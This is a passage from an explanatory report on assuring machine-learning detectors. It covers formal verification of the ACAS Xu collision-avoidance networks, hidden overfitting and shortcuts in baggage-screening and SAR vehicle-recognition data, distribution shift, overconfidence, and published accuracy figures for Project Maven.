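- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's own
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advice.

The developers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Every network has 300 units in six layers.

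Engineers had previously tested the system's family, ACAS X, in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance and speed vary continuously, so a network could give bad advice between two tested points.

One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the drone. Formally, the property covers every input in which the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 or more. For all these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. A computer can check this property because it is defined entirely by the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

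### How Reluplex splits the problem

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a fixed function that replaces negative sums with zero, is the obstacle to a proof. Without it, the network would be one linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, could settle the question quickly.

A tiny network, adapted from an example in Katz and colleagues, shows how to get around this. It has one input *x* and two units, which output max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and it adds the two outputs. The property to prove is that the sum never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. A rough check fails because each unit can reach 1, so the sum might be 2. The next step is to split the problem at the first unit.

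1. If *x* is zero or more, the first unit outputs *x*. The second has a negative or zero sum, so it outputs 0. The total is *x*, which is at most 1.
2. If *x* is zero or less, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*. The total is −*x*, which is again at most 1.

Each case is linear and easy to check, and together they cover every *x* in the range, including the infinitely many values that testing would miss. One split was enough for both units because fixing the state of the first also fixed the state of the second.

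With 300 units, splitting at every one would produce 2<sup>300</sup> cases, a 91-digit number. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting as long as it can. It searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions but breaks the property. It treats each unit as two variables, the input sum and the output value, which can be temporarily inconsistent while it adjusts trial values to fit the constraints. It splits a unit only after correcting a mismatch there five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and a unit needs no split once a range lies wholly above or below zero. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

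If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Otherwise, the search gives engineers an input on which the network violates the property. However, Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the running time of all known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### What Reluplex proved

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
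|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores 1,500 or less | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
| Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
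| Four properties, each for one specific situation | 1 each | All proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

These results are much stronger than any number of passed tests could give, but they were slow to produce. One proof for a single network took 50 hours.

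The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable even when the intruder was far away. The fault was in the property, so the properties used in formal verification need to be validated, just as the requirements for ordinary software do. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

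The proofs also cover less than their wording suggests. In the head-on property, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet apart, so they will meet or pass in less than a second. The proof rules out one absurd piece of advice at that moment, but it does not show that the drone would have turned in time. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that following the advice avoids collisions. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed and monitored the rounding error, which they acknowledge falls short of a guarantee.

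### Larger networks since 2017

Verification tools have improved greatly. In the 2026 competition, three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. Some of those problems had originally taken days. Eleven teams competed in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

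The largest network in the 2026 set is the image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. It was entered as a challenge, and some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel, so results for medium-sized networks are a better guide. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each, after the organisers of that test had removed the easiest ones. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a baggage scan.

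Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same when every pixel may change by up to a small amount. Developers can train networks to make robustness easier to prove, but at present these networks recognise images poorly. Ladner and colleagues describe one that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It labels 57% of them correctly, and the proof succeeds for only 35% when each pixel may change by about 3% of its range.

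The permitted changes are often tiny. One set of 100 problems tests whether a robot's vision network keeps its answer when the camera moves, for example by 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Three tools settled 99 of them.

A certifier would also have to trust the verification tool. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The worst tool gave 955, largely because of a late bug in how it reported its counterexamples. The competition would not catch every mistake, because the organisers usually do not know the right answers. If a tool wrongly reports a proof, they find out only when another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

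### There is no formula for a weapon

Faster verification tools will not remove the main limitation, which is that a proof needs a precise statement of what the network should do. Engineers can write one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A weapon detector's inputs are pixels, and nobody can specify a weapon in terms of pixels, so engineers cannot formally state the requirement that it detect weapons.

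Proofs of local robustness avoid the problem by starting from an image whose label people already know. They are useful against small disturbances such as sensor noise. But if the detector misses the gun in the original image, a successful proof shows only that it misses the gun in all the nearly identical images too. Turning the gun by 30 degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, so the proof does not apply to the turned gun. The 2026 competition included a simplified object detector for 52-by-52-pixel images. Its property has the same form, requiring the network to still find the same object with at least one of its boxes after a small change.

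Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates the images. In one set of problems, this generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The network under test then estimates the distance from the picture. Joined together, the two networks have only five inputs. The property to be proved, that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator, is simple to write. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding a counterexample in 12. These proofs cover something that matters for safety, but the approach only moves the missing specification into the generator, because nobody can prove that the generator can produce an image of every vehicle a real camera might see.

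Goodloe concludes that developers should concentrate on uses for which they can write "actionable specifications", meaning requirements precise enough to check. Collision avoidance is one such use, because engineers already know how to build it conventionally. If the learned part of a system has no such specification, another part may have one. For example, an autopilot can check that an aircraft stays inside a permitted area, even if nothing can check that its camera has identified an object correctly. This advice is sound, but it doesn't cover recognition, which is the reason for using ML in a scanner.

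### Relying on test results alone

One could reply that a detector's unreadable weights should not matter if it performs well enough, since society already accepts many things it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Airports use dogs to find explosives without examining how the dogs' brains work. Handlers test the dogs by hiding samples and counting how many they find, and they repeat the test from time to time.

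The reply succeeds against anyone who demands an explanation as a condition of use. An explanation is one kind of evidence, and a plausible one can be worth less than a good trial. But without inspection, assurance depends entirely on testing. The test cases have to represent the conditions of use, be new to the developers, and be numerous enough to support the claimed error rate. A change to the network requires new tests, and somebody has to keep counting failures after the system enters service, as drug regulators do with side effects.

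How much assurance a network needs depends on the consequences of an error. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel designed a network that finds airport signs in camera images and considered three uses for it. In one, the system reads signs aloud to a pilot who can already see them. A failure would have little effect on safety, so they placed this use at Level D and relied mainly on testing. They required the network to find more than 95% of signs, a figure they chose arbitrarily. They had about 50 real images from online videos and 500 synthetic ones, 30% of which they set aside for testing. They kept adding synthetic images until the network reached its target on the test set, so that set was no longer new to the developers.

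In the second use, the system brakes the aircraft if the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign, which raises it to Level C. In the third, it guides an aircraft with no pilot, at Level B or A. The network could be identical in all three. A 5% miss rate, measured on 150 synthetic images and a few dozen real ones, may be tolerable for spoken alerts in the cockpit, but it would fall far short of what is needed for an aircraft that steers by the signs.

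## Hidden overfitting: good test scores from a detector that has learned the wrong thing

If inspecting a network proves little, developers have to rely on its test score. A test on held-back bags exposes ordinary overfitting, where the detector might get 99.9% of its training bags right but only 80% of the held-back ones. The same test misses hidden overfitting, because the detector might score 98% on both sets of bags but 80% at the airport.

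Hidden overfitting can happen in four ways. Developers may reuse the same test set so often that they end up tuning the detector to it. Near-copies of training images may leak into the test set. The training and test data may share a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in those data but isn't what makes an object a threat. Finally, several detectors may reach the same score by different means, only some of which work on other data. This last problem is called underspecification.

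### Repeated use of one test set

Suppose a developer finishes a detector and only then runs it on *n* test images, drawn at random from the images it will meet in use. The share it gets right will differ a little from its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the difference. With probability at least 1 − *d*, it is no larger than

error = √( ln(2/*d*) / (2*n*) ).

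For 2,000 images and *d* = 0.05, this is about 3.0 percentage points, so a score of 95% means the true accuracy is very probably between 92% and 98%. The formula also works for the miss rate, but *n* is then the number of test images that contain threats. If half of the 2,000 do, the margin grows to 4.3 points. Many published tests are far smaller. *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* (Wang, Bhowmik and Breckon, 2020) tested handgun detectors on random fifths of 267 CT-scanned bags. Each fifth has about 56 handguns, which gives a margin of about 18 points on the miss rate.

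If the developer tests 1,000 detectors and keeps the one with the highest score, the choice favours detectors that scored well by luck. For the margin to cover all 1,000 at once, ln(2/*d*) in the formula becomes ln(2 × 1,000/*d*), which raises the margin to about 5.1 points. That is a small increase for so many attempts, but the new margin is valid only if the developer fixes all 1,000 detectors before seeing any scores.

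Developers usually look at a test score, change something and test again, so each new detector depends partly on the test images. An artificial example shows how much this can inflate a score. Suppose a test set has 2,000 images, half with threats, and 1,000 "detectors" guess at random but always give the same answer for the same image. By luck, each scores slightly above or below 50%. If a developer reverses the answers of every detector that scored below 50% and then lets all 1,000 vote, the majority vote is right about 71% of the time on the same test images. On new images it is right 50% of the time, because it contains no information about threats.

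The best single guesser would probably have reached only about 54%, well within the margin for 1,000 fixed candidates. The vote needs a much wider margin, because the scores decided which guessers to reverse and there were 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible combinations. For that many candidates, the formula gives a margin of about 42 points, which is too wide to be useful. Developers who keep a change whenever it raises the test score are following a milder form of the same procedure. The airport-sign team did something similar when it worked towards a target on its own test set.

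The cleanest remedy is to use each test set once. If that costs too much, developers can use a test set more times with a "reusable holdout", which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015. Developers never see the test images or the exact test scores. Instead, a program compares each detector's test score with its training score. If the two agree within a slightly randomised tolerance, the program reports only the training score, so the developers learn almost nothing about the test images. If they disagree, it reports the test score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, after which the developers need a new test set.

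With a training set of the same size and a tolerance of five points, the program would return the training score for nearly all of the 1,000 guessers. The developers could therefore tune the vote only to the training images, and the program would reveal the gap between the vote's training and test scores as soon as they submitted it. The noise makes individual results less precise, so the method works better with large test sets. It also would not detect a fault that the training and test images share.

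### Leakage between training and test images

A detector can do well on a test image because it has seen almost the same image in training. This is likely with baggage data because packing bags is slow. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) describes a data collection that took more than 400 hours of work. To save time, the packers used one bag for several threats in turn, changed only some of its harmless contents between scans, and scanned it in several positions. A random split of such images would often put the same bag in both the training and test sets.

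The threats repeat too. The collection's 3,366 images of blunt weapons show only ten different weapons. The best network reached an average precision of 0.98 on blunt weapons. (Average precision combines detection and false alarms over all thresholds into a single number, with 1 as a perfect score, and "mean average precision" is its average over several kinds of object.) No matter how the images are divided between training and testing, that score covers only ten objects and gives little reason to expect the same performance on an eleventh. The *n* in Hoeffding's formula is the number of independent cases, which here is far smaller than 3,366.

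The usual precaution is to split the data by group, so that every image of a given bag or weapon is on the same side of the training/test split. This has to happen before anyone makes rotated or edited copies.

A network trained on artificial images might learn to find flaws in those images instead of weapons, including flaws too faint for a person to see. Screening companies have long used "threat image projection", which superimposes the image of a weapon on the scan of a harmless bag, to check whether human screeners are paying attention. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon (2020), in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, report that early attempts to do this in three dimensions left visible flaws that gave the inserted weapon away.

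Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, compared real and inserted threats directly. Their real set had 7,603 X-ray images of bags with firearms, firearm parts or knives. For the artificial set, they inserted 123 different objects into 3,366 scans of harmless bags to make the same number of images. They also made a third set of that size, half real and half artificial. They trained the same type of network on each set and measured its mean average precision on both kinds of test image:

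| Training images | Test on real threats | Test on inserted threats |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Inserted threats | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Half of each | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On real test images, the networks trained on real and artificial images differ by 0.10, and by 0.19 for knives. Testing only on inserted threats would suggest that the two kinds of training images were equally good. Bhowmik and colleagues attribute the gap to the small variety of objects in the artificial set. Each object appears in about 60 images, so the artificial test is likely to include objects that also appear in the artificial training images. But the network trained on real threats also scored 0.91 on the artificial test, which suggests that inserted threats are easier to find.

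The network trained on inserted threats still reached 0.78 on real images, which have no traces of insertion, so it can't have relied mainly on those traces. Artificial images are therefore somewhat useful for training. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) found that images from a generative model improved detection when they supplemented real ones. That is compatible with the 2019 result, because Bhowmik and colleagues built their mixed set by replacing half of the real images, not by adding to them. Neither result shows that inserted threats are a good substitute for real ones in the final test.

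### Shortcuts in staged baggage data

In the best-known story about shortcuts, an army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, then failed in the field. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

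There is no known report of this experiment, and different versions disagree about the weather and about whose tanks they were. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published one version in 1992. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who has collected many others, traces the story to the 1960s, when researchers were working on detecting tanks in aerial photographs. He thinks it probably grew out of a question someone asked about such work, and that the failure never happened. The story illustrates a shortcut fairly well, but it is not evidence that a real detector learned one.

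Baggage screening provides a documented case. *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (Sigman, Spell and colleagues, 2020) used X-ray images from two sources. The first was bags that contractors had packed with threats and scanned, so every image contained a threat. The second was ordinary passengers' bags scanned at checkpoints, which the researchers assumed contained no threats. Scans of passenger bags are easy to collect in large numbers, and training on them should teach a network what harmless clutter looks like.

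When Sigman and colleagues simply added the passenger bags to the training data as examples without threats, the network raised no false alarms on new passenger bags but still made the usual errors on new staged bags. The researchers concluded that it could distinguish between the two sources of images and had learned to treat every checkpoint image as threat-free. They did not establish how it distinguished them, but suggest that it may have used noise at the edges of the images, peculiarities of the laboratory scanners, or the way bags crowd together on a real conveyor.

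Such a network would score very well on held-back data, with good detection on staged bags and no false alarms on passengers' bags. But in service every bag comes from a checkpoint, and the network might ignore a gun for that reason alone. Testing for this would require images of guns sent through a checkpoint scanner under normal conditions, which neither source contains.

Sigman and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut during training. They added two small networks trained to predict an image's source from the detector's internal calculations, and trained the detector to make those predictions fail. For staged bags, the networks received only the regions outside the threat, because the threat itself would have revealed the source. The change slightly improved detection of most kinds of threat in staged test bags. Average precision rose from 0.931 to 0.955 for guns on one manufacturer's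 scanner, and from 0.894 to 0.914 for knives on another's.

The results on passengers' bags matter most, because the method was meant to reduce false alarms on those bags without losing detection. Sigman and colleagues withheld those results for reasons of national security. The published figures show that the method does little harm on staged bags, but they can't show that the detector would find a gun at a checkpoint.

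Other developers probably face the same temptation. Sandia National Laboratories' *Open Threat Assessment Platform* (2019) lists 33,000 scans of ordinary cabin bags from airports and, from a separate collection, 1,500 scans of threats. It recommends using the ordinary bags to reduce false alarms and the threat scans to improve detection. This is sensible, but a network trained on both could learn to tell the two collections apart.

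A stricter defence is to withhold the cue from the network. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notes that US guidelines prohibit using a threat's shape as a criterion for detecting explosives, presumably because explosives can take almost any shape. Its recognisers comply by examining only a small neighbourhood of each point in the scan, so they never receive the overall shape. This defence requires somebody to think of the cue first, and nobody had a rule about the spacing of bags on a conveyor.

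### Radar recognisers and the ground around the vehicle

An even older example comes from military target recognition. MSTAR is a public set of radar images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The US Air Force's research laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released it in the late 1990s. The images were made with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along a flight path into a picture of the ground. In the standard test, the training images were taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15 degrees. Modern networks identify the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time.

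Some of this success comes from the ground around the vehicles. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that images of one vehicle type often share a background, and it cites a network that identified over 40% of the vehicles after training on the background alone. All the sites were flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the radar echo. They found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground varied from type to type in nearly the same way in the training and test sets. A network can use that ratio and the texture of the ground to narrow down the vehicle type.

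Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits German researchers with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods exploited the matching backgrounds. Shaya repeated the check with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, training and testing it separately on three versions of the images: one complete, one with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and one with everything outside such a square blanked out. Shaya then did the same with ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Its developers intended it to be harder than MSTAR.

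| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle blanked out | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Surroundings blanked out | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR figure with the vehicle blanked out comes from images in which only a frame 16 pixels wide was left. The blank square was always the same size, so it gave no clue to the vehicle's size. On ATRNet-STAR, the square's position could have been a clue, so Shaya tested for this with images that showed only the position. The network got 5.2% of those right, so position explains little of the 63.3%.

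These figures prove that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network uses it when the vehicle is also visible, because Shaya trained a fresh network for each version. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested this more directly in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, training a network on whole MSTAR images and blacking out parts of only the test images. According to Shaya's summary, accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the background and to 27% without the vehicle. The black areas may have caused part of the fall, since the training images had none. Another study that Shaya cites avoided this problem by replacing the background with different ground, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.

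However, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) applied three explanation methods to a network trained on MSTAR and concluded that it classified the vehicles from target information alone. Such methods can mislead, but it is also possible that some networks rely on the ground and others do not. The standard test score cannot show which ones do.

Shaya trained the network on ATRNet-STAR images from two simple scenes, where it scored 96.8% on held-back images. On three scenes with more clutter, its accuracy fell to 22.8%. Blanking out the surroundings raised accuracy there by 8 percentage points, so the background shortcut was now causing errors.

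But 8 points is a small part of the 74-point fall, so the shortcut does not explain the whole failure. It may explain more than 8 points, because Shaya left a square of 80 by 80 pixels visible. A typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the visible area was still ground.

Leakage may also inflate the results for the same scenes. Shaya avoids re-dividing the images at random because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical and would end up in both the training and test sets. But Shaya uses the official ATRNet-STAR split for that test, which is also random, so the same objection applies to the 90.8%.

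### Detectors that tie on the test and differ in use

Even without an obvious shortcut, detectors with similar test scores can perform differently when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained groups of networks with the same data and procedure, varying only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks in a group scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more when the researchers blurred the photographs or reduced the contrast. The same happened when medical networks were tested on retinal images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Neither the training procedure nor the ordinary test favoured the networks that would cope better with these changes.

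An experiment with baggage scanners has a similar pattern, although it compares different types of network. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used one set of images from a Smiths Detection scanner, with threats placed in cabin bags, and another from a Nuctech scanner in a metro system. They trained networks on each set and tested them on both. Two types, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both had a mean average precision of 0.86 for guns and knives after training and testing on the metro images. On the cabin bags, Faster R-CNN scored 0.91 and RetinaNet 0.76. (The paper's abstract gives 0.87 as the cross-scanner result, but that would still leave a wide gap.)

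A developer with only the metro images would have had no reason to prefer one detector to the other. The change of scanner doesn't account for the whole gap, because RetinaNet was also worse at finding the knives in cabin bags when Gaus and colleagues trained it on those bags.

The results for Faster R-CNN are good evidence that a detector can transfer to another scanner. In the opposite direction, trained on cabin-bag images and tested on metro images, Faster R-CNN scored 0.85, almost as high as the version trained on metro images. A network that depended on the peculiarities of one scanner would not have scored this high.

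Gaus and colleagues then tested on images from a third manufacturer's scanner, 200 of real threats and 200 of harmless L-shaped metal objects that resembled guns. Faster R-CNN, trained on the cabin bags, raised an alarm for 11.5% of the harmless objects, so it had learned more about guns than that they are L-shaped metal. But it found only 81% of the real threats, compared with 99.87%, and no false alarms, on its original test set. The scanner, the bags and the threats all differed from those in training, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop.

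Li and colleagues measured how much each part of an MSTAR image contributed to the networks' scores. They used the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding one region over all combinations of the other regions. Two networks had almost equal test accuracy, 98.0% and 98.2%, but the background contributed 38% of the first network's scores and 50% of the second's. When the researchers evened out the differences in brightness between vehicle and ground, the background's share fell, but the larger networks still relied on the texture of the ground.

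Shaya found another such pair in SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and ConvNeXt, which was first trained on ordinary photographs. Both scored 99.1% on complete MSTAR images. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%, so SARATR-X was better at using the background, although one might expect its radar training to make it rely more on the vehicle. Shaya suspects that this training taught it to model terrain, but did not test this. Such background-only checks take only one or two extra rounds of training, and Shaya recommends reporting them next to every accuracy figure.

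### What fresh test sets show about rankings

Recht and colleagues (2019) found evidence against the concern that repeated use of a test set leads to overfitting. They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two public collections of photographs on which researchers had compared networks for years, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. If researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images through years of reuse, the networks with the highest scores should have lost their lead on the new ones.

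The models' ranking stayed much the same on the new test sets, although accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Improvements on the old test set corresponded to even larger improvements on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old test sets had been reused. Repeated testing therefore seems to do much less harm in practice than the voting example would suggest. This is more reassuring for large public test sets, such as CIFAR-10's with 10,000 images, than for a test with 56 handguns.

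The new photographs also came from the same sources as the old ones, so any shortcut in the old data was probably still there. Rankings are less stable when the conditions also change. On the new scenes in ATRNet-STAR, ConvNeXt beat SARATR-X by 22.8% to 16.8% in Shaya's tests, but SARATR-X led by 19.5% to 16.5% in the official results. Shaya attributes the difference in order to details of the training.

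A perfectly stable ranking would let a developer choose the best detector, but it wouldn't show a certifier whether any of them is good enough. Suppose three detectors miss 1%, 2% and 3% of threats in the test and 12%, 14% and 17% in service, and the limit is 5%. The ranking is the same, but all three pass the test and none should be in use. Keeping the test secret, as certifiers of baggage scanners do, prevents developers from tuning to it, but it doesn't help if the certifier's bags contain the same shortcut as the developer's.

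## New conditions and deliberate evasion

A detector can pass a fair test, on new images that contain no shortcut, and still fail in service, because the test measures performance only in the conditions that produced the images. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a detector and those in which it operates. Unlike hidden overfitting, which makes a test score too high from the start, distribution shift occurs when the score was correct but conditions have since changed.

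A learned shortcut and a change in conditions can reduce accuracy at the same time. When Shaya's radar recogniser failed on cluttered scenes, the background shortcut accounted for only part of the fall in accuracy, and the new scenes probably accounted for much of the rest. A stricter test might have exposed the shortcut beforehand, but no test can measure the effect of a change nobody has foreseen.

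### Changes in the scene, the sensor and the number of threats

The scene in front of a sensor changes when snow falls, when passengers start to carry a new kind of battery, or when an army repaints its vehicles. The sensor can also change. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, mentions updates to a sensor's software and dirt that slowly builds up on the sensor. Gradual changes are hard to notice because performance declines a little at a time.

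Changes of scene or sensor alter how threats and harmless cases appear in the detector's input, so they can change the miss rate, the false-alarm rate or both. A change in how common threats are affects neither rate, because the miss rate is calculated only from threats and the false-alarm rate only from harmless cases. It does change the probability that a case with a given score is a threat.

Suppose developers test a detector on images, half of which contain threats, and find that 90% of the images that score 0.9 contain one. A score of 0.9 then raises the odds of a threat from 1:1 to 9:1, multiplying them by nine. At a checkpoint where one bag in a million holds a threat, the same score raises the odds from 1 in a million to 9 in a million, or about 1 in 111,000. Anyone who knows roughly how common threats are can make this correction without collecting new images, but no such formula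 exists to correct for snow or a dirty lens.

A detector's overall miss rate can rise because the mix of conditions changes, even if its miss rate in each condition stays the same. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain. If 5% of the test images show heavy rain, the overall miss rate is just under 2%. In a month when 40% of the pedestrians appear in heavy rain, it is 8.6%.

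Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record for each situation, such as "rain, low wind, night". The detector runs without controlling anything, and engineers count its successes and failures in each situation. Each record has an uncertainty of 2 / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of observations, so the uncertainty falls from 1 with no observations to 0.2 with eight and 0.01 with 198. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation by its expected frequency.

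Herd and colleagues applied this to a detector for road scenes and report that it revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate did not show. However, dividing the data by situation leaves less evidence about each one. Three conditions with two values each already make eight situations, and a rare one may have almost no observations. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, which is false if an unlisted condition, such as low sun, also affects it.

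### The Air Force trial of 2021

The best-known military example of distribution shift is an experimental US Air Force target recogniser. It had performed well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile that its sensor viewed at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, as saying the recogniser was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

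The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so nobody can tell from Simpson's account how much the angle contributed, although people often cite the trial as evidence of its effect. Simpson also did not say how many images there were or what counted as a correct answer. His remarks are the only source for the story, and later versions have embellished it. Military Times writes that the recogniser scored 25% "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes a test.

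The recogniser's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said. This could mean that its average stated confidence was 90%, or that it was confident about 90% of its answers. Even in the second case, at least 65% of its answers were both confident and wrong, because only 25% were right.

### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar images

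Calibration is how closely a detector's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the objects that a well-calibrated detector labels with 90% confidence have the right label. If Simpson meant average confidence, his recogniser's confidence was off by 65 percentage points.

A toy detector shows how this can happen. It distinguishes missile launchers from lorries by length alone, and it learned from vehicles between 6 and 12 metres long, of which the launchers were the longer ones. Its confidence that a vehicle is a launcher is

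1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* = 2 × (length − 9).

The detector's confidence that an object is a launcher is 50% at a length of 9 metres, 88% at 10 metres and 99.8% at 12 metres. It assigns more than 99.9999% to a railway carriage 20 metres long, which is higher than for any launcher in its training data. This is because the formula measures how far the object lies on the launcher side of a dividing line, not how much it resembles the training examples.

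Real networks use many more measurements, but most compute their confidence in a similar way in the last step. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a network built from ReLU units assigns almost full confidence to some answer if its input moves far enough from the training data in nearly any direction. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. The proof therefore explains a tendency but doesn't predict a particular failure.

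Training makes the problem worse. The usual loss, −ln(*s*), keeps falling as the score *s* approaches 1, so training keeps raising the confidence of answers that are already right. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were overconfident even on ordinary test images, and that dividing *z* by a constant chosen on validation data largely corrected this. Dividing by 2 would reduce a confidence of 98% to 88%.

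The correction is only as good as the data used to choose the constant. After the same division by 2, the toy detector's confidence on the railway carriage is still 99.998%. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on increasingly distorted images and found that calibration on familiar images was a poor guide to calibration on distorted ones. Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks worked best, but it also got worse as the distortion increased.

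Simpson said that the failure was not the algorithm's fault, because the Air Force had "fed it the wrong training data". The training data probably does explain the poor accuracy. Defense One adds that suitable data can be hard to get, since armed forces may have many images from one angle and very few from any other. But even with more training images from above, the algorithm would still have been overconfident the next time it was given an unfamiliar view.

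### Published accuracy figures for Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses ML to find objects in drone video and satellite images. The name also covers the Maven Smart System, a digital map on which staff plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the map displays labels from separate Maven models and lets people check them. The published accuracy figures are for recognising objects, so they do not measure how well the whole system performs.

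The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Military Times, which still relied on them in 2026, describes them as Pentagon data. A second set comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The Intercept brought this set to a wider public, and *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises The Intercept's article.

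| Who or what, and where | Correct | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 84% | Bloomberg, 2024 |
| Maven, overall | About 60% | Bloomberg, 2024 |
| Maven, bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Bloomberg, 2024 |
| First Maven models, new terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Manson's book, 2026 |

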